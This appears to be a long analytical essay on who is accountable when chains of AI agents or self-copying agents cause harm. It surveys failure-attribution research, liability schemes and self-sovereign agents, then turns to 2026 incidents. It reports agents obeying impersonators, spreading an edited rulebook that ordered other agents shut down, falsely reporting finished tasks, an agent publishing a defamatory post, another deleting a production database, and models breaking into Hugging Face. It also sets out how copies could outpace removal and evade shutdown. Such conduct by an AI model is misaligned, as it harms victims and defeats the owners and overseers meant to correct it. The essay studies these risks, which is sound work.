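Better records make it easier to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with logs of what each agent received and produced. With the full logs, an AI investigator identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and details of the system's setup, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. When the investigator had the full logs and could also test a suspected step by rerunning the system from there, it found the right step 33.3% of the time.

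The travel case shows why logging inputs matters. If the payment company had logged only its agent's outputs, the log would contain the words "payment not confirmed" but wouldn't show whether the request was for $60 or $2,000.

These experiments used older models, and current ones probably do better, but even a better model can't recover information that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

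Sometimes there is also no single right answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently reviewed 289 logs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, for example, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code first. The paper concludes that tests with one correct answer underrate AI models' ability to find the failing step, because a model may choose a step that a competent expert would also choose. Having several plausible answers helps engineers, who can fix several weaknesses at once, but it is less helpful to a judge, because each company could find an honest expert who blames another company.

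The answer also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Under the Who&When rule, the payment agent is probably to blame in the travel case, because a clearer message would have prevented the cancellation. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching an earlier mistake and missed it. Under their rule, the travel firm's assistant is to blame if it was supposed to verify a missing payment before cancelling.

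Researchers can avoid arguments over where a failure began by causing it deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know where each failure began.

But inserting an error can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the agent systems, the runs contained no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A high score on those runs is weak evidence that a model could investigate a real accident.

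In all these experiments, the investigator had one log of the whole run. When a chain spans several companies, each holds its own part of the record and may have commercial, privacy or legal reasons not to share it. Courts can order disclosure, but the victim first has to know which companies to ask.

### Whose instructions did the agent follow?

Even if investigators find the agent that failed, they may still not know who told it to act. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with six agents in a live laboratory setting. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. The agents could also talk to their owners, other people and each other on Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

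The study describes eleven failures by agents running on early software with few restrictions. It was meant to establish that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. But its findings are a problem for any rule that assumes an agent acts for its owner.

The agents carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, as long as the requests weren't obviously harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel where they had already been talking. In a new private channel, it treated the researcher as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

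In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent emailed it a fictional password, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, and the researcher agreed. The reset removed the agent's email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. The agent reported that the password was gone, but the owner could still see the message in his online mailbox.

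Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set up access controls, the developers of the agent software, or the model's developer. They leave the question open. If responsibility follows control, the person who approved the reset and the owner who left the agent open to strangers seem the strongest candidates. But the owner was also the victim. If the lost emails had belonged to a client, the client could reasonably have held the owner responsible and left the owner to seek redress from the researcher.

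Bad instructions can also travel between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to a shared "constitution", a document of rules that the researcher could edit later. The researcher then added a "security test day" on which the agent was to make other agents shut down. The agent tried, and it also sent the link to another agent unprompted. A log of the second agent's conversations might show who sent the link, but not who edited the document or when.

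Agents can pass on useful warnings in the same way. In another case, one agent told another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

The study also found that agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. An entry in the payment company's log that its agent had notified the customer would therefore be weak evidence unless the email server also had a record of the message. The records that matter most in a dispute are those the agent can't write or alter.

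### Could a company take responsibility for the rest of the chain?

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents. At points the parties agree on in advance, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against mistakes by later agents.

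Software owns nothing, so in practice the agent's company would have to accept the liability. In the travel case, the payment company could guarantee the work of any agent its own agent calls. If the screening agent made a mistake, the travel firm could claim from the payment company without investigating the screening firm. Without that guarantee, the payment agent would have to ask someone at the travel firm before using an unfamiliar service.

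A firebreak also reduces how much a claimant has to prove. If a chain has ten hand-offs and the company reached at the second has guaranteed the rest, the claimant has to reconstruct only two. If each hand-off has an independent 0.95 chance of being reconstructed, the chance of reconstructing all those needed rises from 0.60 for ten to 0.90 for two.

The guarantee is useful only if the company behind it can pay, so firebreaks need some assurance that it can, such as insurance or money held in reserve.

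Tomašev and colleagues warn that people whom agents ask for approval too often may start giving it without much thought. They also warn against putting a human in the chain merely to absorb liability, without real control over the result. An employee with ten seconds to approve a screening service they have never heard of would be in that position. It would be better for agents to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a non-refundable trip.

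### Can a formula divide the responsibility?

A firebreak puts all the responsibility on one company. Sun's *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) instead divides it among the agents according to how much authority each one passes on. The paper presents a mathematical framework for deciding how much freedom an agent should give its helpers as risks change. It includes a plan for experiments but no results yet.

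In this framework, each delegation has a share between 0 and 1. At 0, the helper only makes a recommendation. At 1, it acts without any review. An agent's "accountability weight" is the authority that reached it, minus the authority that it passed on. If the shares along a chain are α₁, α₂ and α₃, the three helpers have these weights:

- w₁ = α₁ × (1 − α₂)
- w₂ = α₁ × α₂ × (1 − α₃)
- w₃ = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

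The weights add up to α₁, the share that the originator passed on, because the formula gives the originator no weight of its own. Sun wrongly states that they always add up to 1, and treats α₁ as if it were always 1 in the proof. Suppose the screening agent calls a fourth firm's agent to look up an address, and the shares are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The weights are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8.

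The repair is simple. The originator keeps 1 − α₁, which is 0.2 here. If the companies divided the customer's $2,000 loss by these weights, each would pay the following:

| Company | Authority received | Authority passed on | Weight | Part of the $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel firm | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $400 |
| Payment company | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $800 |
| Screening firm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $400 |
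| Address firm | 0.2 | None | 0.2 | $400 |

More seriously, even after the repair, the travel firm's weight would fall to 0 if it delegated everything, because α₁ would then be 1. If every company did the same, the address firm would bear the entire loss. Under agency law, by contrast, an agent who appoints a subagent remains responsible to the principal, no matter how much of the work it hands over. The formula would also reward carelessness, since a company could reduce its share by reviewing less of its helpers' work, and could escape liability altogether by delegating everything to a company with no money.

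It is also unclear how a court would measure the shares. Sun's framework assigns a number to each delegation, but the company that runs the system designs the method for setting it. The payment company could record that it gave the screening agent 90% of the authority, and the screening firm might reasonably reply that it had only answered a question about a card.

Shares of legal responsibility don't have to add up to 1. The travel firm can owe the customer the full $2,000 while the payment company owes the travel firm some or all of that amount. Such weights would be more useful for dividing the loss between the companies after one of them has paid her. Even then, they should reflect what each company could have prevented.

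## Who answers when a system can copy itself and pay for its own computing?

Every agent in the chain that cancelled the customer's trip belonged to a company, but a system that copies itself may end up belonging to none. Whether that happens depends on where the copies run, who pays for the machines and who can switch them off.

### Copies with and without a deployer

The travel firm normally runs ten copies of its booking assistant, and in summer it runs forty. The firm starts them, pays for them and can shut them down, so it answers for forty copies just as it would for one. The main difference is that a fault can cancel four times as many trips in an hour.

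The assistant might also copy itself without being told to. Suppose a storm closes an airport, and the assistant uses the firm's cloud account to start thirty helpers that rebook stranded customers. Perhaps nobody at the firm knows the helpers exist. But the cloud company bills the firm, the firm can close the account, and a customer whose trip a helper cancels can claim from the firm as before. The firm should worry most about a forgotten helper that keeps rebooking people after the storm has passed.

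But if a copy moves to machines that the firm doesn't rent and can't reach, and pays for them with money it has earned, the firm can't switch it off and the new host doesn't know the firm exists. Only a copy like this has no owner, and even then somebody started the original.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 still had an owner. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls them rogue but not sovereign because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. The models didn't copy themselves elsewhere or look for other computing, so somebody could have cut the power as a last resort.

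The choice of model also affects whether the model's developer can cut off the copies. An assistant built on a rented model can copy its instructions and memory to another machine, but every copy still has to send its requests to the developer, which can refuse them. An assistant built on a downloaded model can copy the weights as well, so its copies can run without the developer.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign?

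Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- It works without real-time human oversight.
- It obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- It can move or copy itself between hosts, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

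Under this definition, the agent need not be conscious or have chosen its own purpose. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the overall goal, such as making money, and that the agent works out how to pursue it.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so they describe four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | End the program or cancel its credentials |
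| 2. Self-funding | Earn money and pay its own bills, while tied to one host or account | Close that account, however much money the agent has |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies with other hosts and pass on its keys and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrite and test its own methods when hosts or markets change | The same, against an agent that adapts to each attempt |

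The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for accountability. One company can still shut down a self-funding agent, however much money it has. Once the agent has copies with several hosts, stopping it takes cooperation between companies that may be in different countries and may not know about each other.

### Can an agent pay its own bills?

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost:

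expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + cloud computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the AI company MiniMax, which says one of its models costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running it for a full week would cost about $168. The two figures belong to different systems, but an agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 left each week.

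The margin is thin. If the agent had to redo a fifth of its work, its costs would rise to about $202 and it would lose money. But it would need only one narrow line of business and some savings to cover unprofitable weeks.

### Do copies appear faster than hosts remove them?

To persist, a self-funding agent that copies itself must also start new copies faster than hosts and authorities remove them.

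Suppose a system has ten copies, and each produces an average of 0.2 new copies a week and faces removal at a rate of 0.15 a week. The population then grows at a rate of 0.05 a week, and the expected number of copies after a year is 10 × e^(0.05 × 52), or about 135. If the removal rate rises to 0.25, the population shrinks at a rate of 0.05 a week, and the expected number after a year is about 0.7.

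A difference of less than three weeks in a copy's average life separates these outcomes. A copy lasts just under seven weeks on average at a removal rate of 0.15, and four weeks at 0.25. Hosts would have to bring that average below five weeks and keep it there, but they wouldn't have to catch every copy at once.

Luck also matters, especially when there are few copies. If copies survive or fail independently, a line started by a single copy with the more favourable rates still has a 75% chance of dying out, and starting with ten copies cuts that chance to about 6%. In practice, their survival is probably linked, because a host that learns to recognise one copy can remove all the others on its machines the same day.

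The two conditions are also connected, because copies cost money. If a new copy costs $160 to set up, a surplus of $32 a week pays for one every five weeks, which is the rate of 0.2 in the example. If weekly revenue then falls by 4%, from $200 to $192, the surplus pays for only 0.15 new copies a week, and the growth stops.

Revenue probably would drop, since the copies would compete for the same work. Ball expects competition to push down the price of online gig work until agents earn no more than a subsistence income. The figure of 135 is therefore a poor forecast for agents that all sell the same thing, but it is more realistic for agents that keep finding new work or that steal.

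### Nobody to address, or nobody who can stop it

Suppose an ownerless copy of the booking assistant sets up its own travel website, and the customer pays it $2,000 for a trip that it never books. If nobody can discover who launched the copy, she faces what Hu and Rong call an accountability gap. If she traces it to a former programmer at the travel firm who can no longer control it, she faces what they call an incapacitation gap.

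The accountability gap is more severe than the responsibility gap Matthias described, because there is nobody to question about a system that copies itself and pays for its own computing. The makers of the elevator in his example were available to answer questions, even if it was unfair to blame them.

Hu and Rong argue that either gap alone defeats any governance that works by telling somebody what to do. That seems right for the accountability gap but too strong for the incapacitation gap. The programmer can't stop the agent, but a court can still make the programmer compensate the customer. That prospect may also deter other programmers while they still have control of their agents.

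The later history of Tornado Cash, Hu and Rong's main example, supports this narrower reading, because its developers arranged their own inability to stop it. Tornado Cash is a "mixer" made of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. It pools many people's cryptocurrency and lets each of them withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides where the money came from. According to the US appeals court judgment in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the developers could at first change the main contracts, but they permanently gave up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

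In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The statute allowed the government to block property in which a foreign person had an interest. In November 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't block Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts because they were nobody's property. A lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains, the appeals court replied that, unlike a vending machine, the contracts had no owner. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court.

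Courts have convicted two of Tornado Cash's developers. Alexey Pertsev received a prison sentence in May 2024, and The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024) reports that he appealed within days. Coin Center's *Expert opinion to the Court of Appeal in the Netherlands*, written at his lawyers' request, supports the appeal. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run a business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

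So a law that works by freezing property failed because the system had no owner, but the lack of an owner didn't protect the people who had built it. Hu and Rong cite research showing that transactions fell sharply while the sanctions lasted because intermediaries complied, even though the contracts kept working. Willett remarked that Congress could update the statute, so the gap in it may not be permanent.

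Tornado Cash is an imperfect precedent for AI. Its contracts do nothing until a user calls them, and a fee covers the cost of each transaction. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of the blockchain, so no one computer's owner can remove a contract. But a capable language model needs expensive chips the whole time it runs, and someone has to keep those chips running.

### Which AI did it?

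Copying also makes it harder to say which system caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets a future version of Anthropic's Claude speed up a slow internet connection, and Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model, while a group of cheap open-source Qwen agents tests the router and looks for nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them, and twenty minutes later it reports that the connection could be 60% better.

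Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including one belonging to a defence contractor. The homeowner asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents shut down months ago. They had consulted a network-mapping service called MeshBoost, which says it only passes on users' data. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

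Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI agents there are in this story. The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. The Qwen agents could count as separate agents or as tools of the others. The answer depends on why we are asking, and there are two main reasons to ask.

One purpose is to find a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin identity". The number of Claudes often doesn't matter for this purpose, because if all eighteen ran under the homeowner's account, they all lead to the same person. The unclaimed build is harder to trace because it may have worked for MeshBoost or for a stranger. Arbel and colleagues offer a version of events in which one user had set an AI to take over home networks, its Qwen helpers laid a trap, and an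 innocent Claude fell into it. The homeowner's records would fit that version too.

People who run agents risk liability for what the agents do, so even a careful user may prefer agents that are hard to trace back to them. Starting another copy under a misleading name is also much easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

The other reason for counting agents is to change the behaviour of the AI itself. This requires "thick identity", which sorts AI systems into lasting units with their own coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about Anna. If the twins are content as long as either succeeds, Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them.

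A self-copying agent may resemble the second pair of twins. If 135 copies share the goal of making money, fining one achieves little when that copy can first send its money to the others. Deleting it leaves 134 copies with the same goal. But if the copies have developed different goals, deleting all of them for what one did could remove many that did no harm.

For copies inside the travel firm's account, thin identity is usually enough, because the firm can pay compensation and change every copy at once. Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity inadequate in general, since even a careful principal can't foresee or supervise everything an agent decides. Thick identity matters most when the principal is dead, penniless or impossible to find. Legal consequences that reach the agent itself would then help, and Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation" to provide them.

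### How close are self-sovereign agents?

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sovereign agent, but they cited several partial ones. The most developed is Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024. According to Hu and Rong, who studied it, each of its agents issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its own computing. An agent produces offspring when the total value of its token passes a threshold. The offspring differ slightly from their parent, for example in how often they post on social media. By May 2026 the system had produced five generations.

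Spore.fun's agents run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't look into. Hu and Rong report that the people who launched Spore.fun can't inspect the agents' processes, take their money or stop them. Those people can still be held responsible because they had a choice about the design, so this is an incapacitation gap (an inability to stop the agents) more than an accountability gap.

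Spore.fun is weaker evidence of economic independence. Qu and colleagues note that most such systems have a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty "meme coins", and that a change in one platform's policy could end it. Spore.fun's agents depend on speculators buying their tokens, and that income might not last if thousands of similar agents sold tokens too.

Evidence about how well AI agents do ordinary work is changing quickly. In October 2025, the best agents completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance work, to an acceptable standard. That result is now too old to be good evidence of what agents can earn. Earlier in 2026, Arbel and colleagues described AI systems that could complete software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. In November 2026, the evaluator METR put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models,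 at a 50% success rate.

Success rates alone don't show whether an agent makes a profit. Suppose an agent attempts 100 jobs that pay $50 each and completes 30 of them, earning $1,500. It makes a $500 profit if each attempt costs $10, but loses $500 if each costs $20. Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure revenue and cost together, so even a much better score on freelance work wouldn't show that an agent could support itself.

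In controlled tests, AI systems have already made working copies of themselves. Ball thinks the best current systems may well have all the abilities that self-sovereignty requires. The main remaining doubt is whether an agent can use them together for months without going broke, making a ruinous mistake or breaking its own software while trying to improve it.

### What if the owner dies?

An agent could also lose its owner without escaping or being built for independence. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers an agent that trades on a blockchain and pays for its own computing. Its owner may die or lose the password that controls it. If the owner is an online collective, its members may lose interest. The blockchain does not record the change, so the agent keeps trading. If it runs out of money, it freezes, but anyone can restart it by sending it funds, even decades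 later.

Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. While the owner is alive, somebody can notice that the agent has changed and correct it. After the owner dies, only the market shapes the agent, and whatever behaviour keeps it solvent persists. Such an agent can do harm without malfunctioning, just as free-ranging cats in the United States kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year through normal hunting.

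Existing law can make someone responsible for a "feral" agent after its owner dies. The owner's property and debts generally pass to an estate, and an executor can take charge of a trading agent as they would a shop. The customer could claim her $2,000 from the estate if it had any money. But if only the owner knew the password, the executor has a legal duty but cannot carry it out. If the owner used a false name, the executor may never learn that the agent exists.

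To explore a remedy, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. They also looked for ways to defeat it. Thieves could forge a living owner's death record and inherit the agents. An agent could hire people to pass identity checks on its behalf, and so become its own heir. Any real rule that demands a human owner has the same weakness, because it depends on reliably checking that the owner is human.

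### Somebody owns the machines

The strongest practical objection to the idea of an unstoppable agent is that it has to run somewhere. Ball expects self-sovereign agents to appear, but still regards the cost of computing as the only natural limit on their spread. Ordinary malware can copy itself almost for free, whereas a large language model needs costly hardware and electricity. The company hosting the agent has an address and can turn off the machine.

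Hu and Rong reply that computing markets such as Akash and io.net let anyone rent out processing power to anyone else, with software matching the two sides. If a job runs in a trusted execution environment, the machine's owner can't see what it is, but can still turn the machine off. The owner has no reason to do so, but an authority could supply one if it knew where the agent was. Hosts that check their customers would discover the agent sooner.

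The agent depends on other businesses too. Hu and Fangting suggest that websites could stop listing a feral agent's services, and that companies issuing digital currencies tied to the dollar could freeze its money. They call this "quarantine rather than culling". An agent with a margin of $32 a week could become unable to pay for its computing if it lost one important customer or payment service.

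The objection is weaker against an agent that breaks into other people's computers, because it doesn't pay for them and the break-even condition hardly applies. Theft has limits, since the largest models need more hardware than most people have at home, and a company will want to know why its expensive chips are suddenly busy. Still, a smaller model could hide on many ordinary machines, and their owners, who never agreed to host it, would be victims.

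Qu and colleagues conclude that control by hosts and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents become, not whether they exist. They add that even a few could do great damage, as early malware did. The number still matters a good deal to accountability, because the authorities can investigate each of a dozen agents, but most victims will get no help if there are a million.

### Can the person who launched it stay liable?

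People who lose control of something dangerous usually remain legally responsible for it. In common-law countries, someone who keeps a tiger is generally strictly liable for the harm it does, even after it escapes. Similar rules apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A court or legislature could treat launching a self-copying agent the same way.

Strict liability fits this case better than it fits booking assistants, because releasing an agent designed to run beyond anyone's control is dangerous and uncommon. Whoever releases one resembles the driver with epilepsy in the reply to Matthias, but may have wanted to lose control.

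Under the traditional American rule, the keeper of a native wild animal is no longer strictly liable once it has escaped and returned to its natural state. A defendant might argue that an agent that has supported itself online for five years is in a similar position. Hu and Fangting note that the law makes it a crime to abandon a domestic animal, which stops owners from escaping their duties by releasing it. A rule for agents would need to be just as clear that releasing an agent doesn't end liability.

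Qu and colleagues propose something similar. Authorities could seize an agent's funds, and anyone who materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it would keep a residual liability, particularly if they left out required safeguards.

Liability for those who benefit could be especially useful, because payments leave a record. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide an agent's earnings. Each copy may keep everything it earns, all copies may share one wallet with the developer, or each copy may send the developer part of its surplus, like a tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear early, since most developers want a return. Cryptocurrency payments are public, and Willett explains that anyone who can match an address to a person can then see that person's other transactions through that address. Mixers such as Tornado Cash are designed to hide these links,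 so investigators may still be unable to trace the money.

Continuing liability would be less useful once the harm exceeded the launcher's assets. Suppose each copy in the growing population causes $100 of harm a week. The harm would total about $249,000 in the first year and $3.4 million in the second. A launcher with $100,000 in assets couldn't pay for even half of the first year's harm, and would have no financial reason to care about the second year's.

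The threat of liability won't deter some people who launch agents. Qu and colleagues expect some people to release agents anonymously, as an experiment, for ideological reasons or out of malice. Ball has met people who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, some as a kind of performance art. But Ball describes some of them as quite well-resourced, and those people have a lot to lose from a rule of continuing liability if they can't hide their part in the release.

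An accidental escape is easier to deal with. If the travel firm's assistant ran on a downloaded model and copied itself to another host, the firm would probably still have the original, its records and its bank account. Strict liability for the escaped copies would give the firm a good reason to keep the assistant away from spare cash and from accounts that can rent computing.

### Should the law ban self-sovereign agents?

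Ball argues that it would mostly be a mistake for governments to go further and ban self-sovereign agents altogether. In Ball's view, such agents are inevitable, because the abilities that make an agent useful for long tasks also help it keep running, and no country can impose good alignment on every developer worldwide. Some of these agents will commit crimes, but others may do honest work cheaply. If the law bars them all from legitimate business, only those that live by crime will survive, much as drug prohibition left the trade to criminals. Ball would instead give agents persistent identifiers, freeze the assets of those that break the law, and let the rest trade.

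Crime is a serious risk in either case. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for a harmless purpose may drift into spam or fraud if it finds they pay better. Hu and Fangting describe a scenario, credited to a scholar named Krook, in which an agent plans a crime and hires workers from online labour platforms to do small parts of it. The workers don't know enough about the plan to be guilty, and the agent has no intent that the law recognises.

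Ball may be right that somebody will inevitably release such an agent, but that doesn't determine how many will survive, which depends on their income and on how quickly hosts remove them. Ball is openly uncertain about that number. A ban would make it harder for agents to find honest work and would also give hosts a clear instruction to remove them, so there would probably be fewer agents, with a larger share of them earning money from crime. Whether people would be safer depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

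A narrower option than banning the agents would be to forbid people to launch one without naming somebody who will remain liable for it and showing that this person can pay. Agents used for honest business could then operate legally, and the customer who lost $2,000 to an agent's website would have someone to sue. People who release agents anonymously would ignore the rule, but hosts could use it to refuse any agent for which nobody had been named as liable.

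## How hard has it been to find the responsible party in real incidents?

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 all had an owner, unlike the imagined travel website that took the customer's $2,000. One victim knew who the owner was immediately, another found out after 72 days, and in a third case the owner came forward but never gave a name.

### An attack on a software volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free plotting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the changes is involved. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change, which Shambaugh rejected as a matter of routine. The agent then published a 1,100-word post on its own blog accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026),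 Shambaugh's first account of the episode, describes how the agent searched the internet for his personal information and presented invented details as fact.

The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation. He expected most people to see that something odd had happened, but wondered what would happen if a future employer asked a chatbot to review his application and the chatbot found the post. An interviewer for the Casualty Actuarial Society says Shambaugh gave up a great deal of privacy to tell his story.

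MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so there was no central company to contact. Shambaugh and a helper plotted the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. He reports in a follow-up on The Shamblog that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that a machine was doing the work, but it didn't identify the owner. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and suggested proving ownership by posting a secret key from one of the agent's accounts.

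The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to the operator's statement on The Shamblog, the project was a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, and when the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent had its own accounts on a separate virtual machine. It also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

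The Decoder reports that the operator apologised. Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted, and pointed out that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI. How much blame the operator deserves depends on which is true, but the responsible party is the same unnamed person in all three cases. Even if the agent acted on its own, somebody gave it a blog, told it to answer critics without asking first, and didn't check what it published. A lawyer could make a reasonable negligence case out of that if the operator were identified.

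Shambaugh didn't try every way of finding the operator. He had clues to the person's location but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt. A court might also have ordered GitHub to hand over its records of who opened the account and from which network address, but that would have taken time and money and might have produced only a false name.

The same week, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the attack with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the story and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised by name. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working properly. Both cases involved AI text that misrepresented him, but readers knew whom to complain to only in the Ars Technica case.

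### The deleted database at PocketOS

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April was working for PocketOS. It was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the cloud company Railway's servers. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent wiped the live data and all the backups stored with it. PocketOS's car rental clients use its software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and some cannot operate without it. The disruption lasted about 30 hours.

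The operator was already known, since the victim had deployed the agent itself. The dispute was over which of four companies should have prevented the loss. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model's behaviour. He objected to the missing confirmation step, to backups stored on the same volume as the live data, and to access tokens with broad permissions. Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers.

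Crane has a point, because Railway could add a confirmation step for every client at once. But PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere, which would have protected it against mistakes by employees as well as agents. Both companies bear some responsibility under the test of who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, and Cursor may too.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that the data had been restored. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (ChatAI, 2026) says that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour of joining the discussion of Crane's post. That post had 4.5 million views, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

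Getting the data back doesn't settle who should pay for the lost hours. A rental company that couldn't see its Saturday bookings would have its simplest claim against PocketOS, under the contract between them. PocketOS could then take the matter up with its own suppliers, as the travel firm could with the payment company.

### Eleven days at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim knew fairly early that an AI system was responsible, but not whose it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

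Fortune (2026) dates the first entry to 9 July. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, fills in how the two companies worked out that they were looking at the same event:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 13–16 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, and OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether it is among those affected |
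| 19 | OpenAI links an attack on its own systems to its models' hacking tests, and starts cancelling exposed credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learns that they are already dead, and realises that its own models were the intruder |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Identifying the responsible party took 11 days from the first entry, and the public learned who it was a day later. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company still hadn't named a culprit.

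According to Fortune, Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions by the agent, most of which failed or led nowhere. Those records showed in detail what the agent had done, but not who ran it. That information was in OpenAI's records. OpenAI was in contact with its victim, Hugging Face, for four days before a routine request about stolen credentials led it to make the connection. This might have taken much longer if OpenAI hadn't been investigating its own systems.

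Philipp Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. An outside test system involved in the incident had carried the name of a known research project, but the project's maintainers had nothing to do with it. An unidentified third party had set it up. So even a company with unusually good technical staff and its own AI tools to analyse the attack found it hard to attribute every part of the incident correctly.

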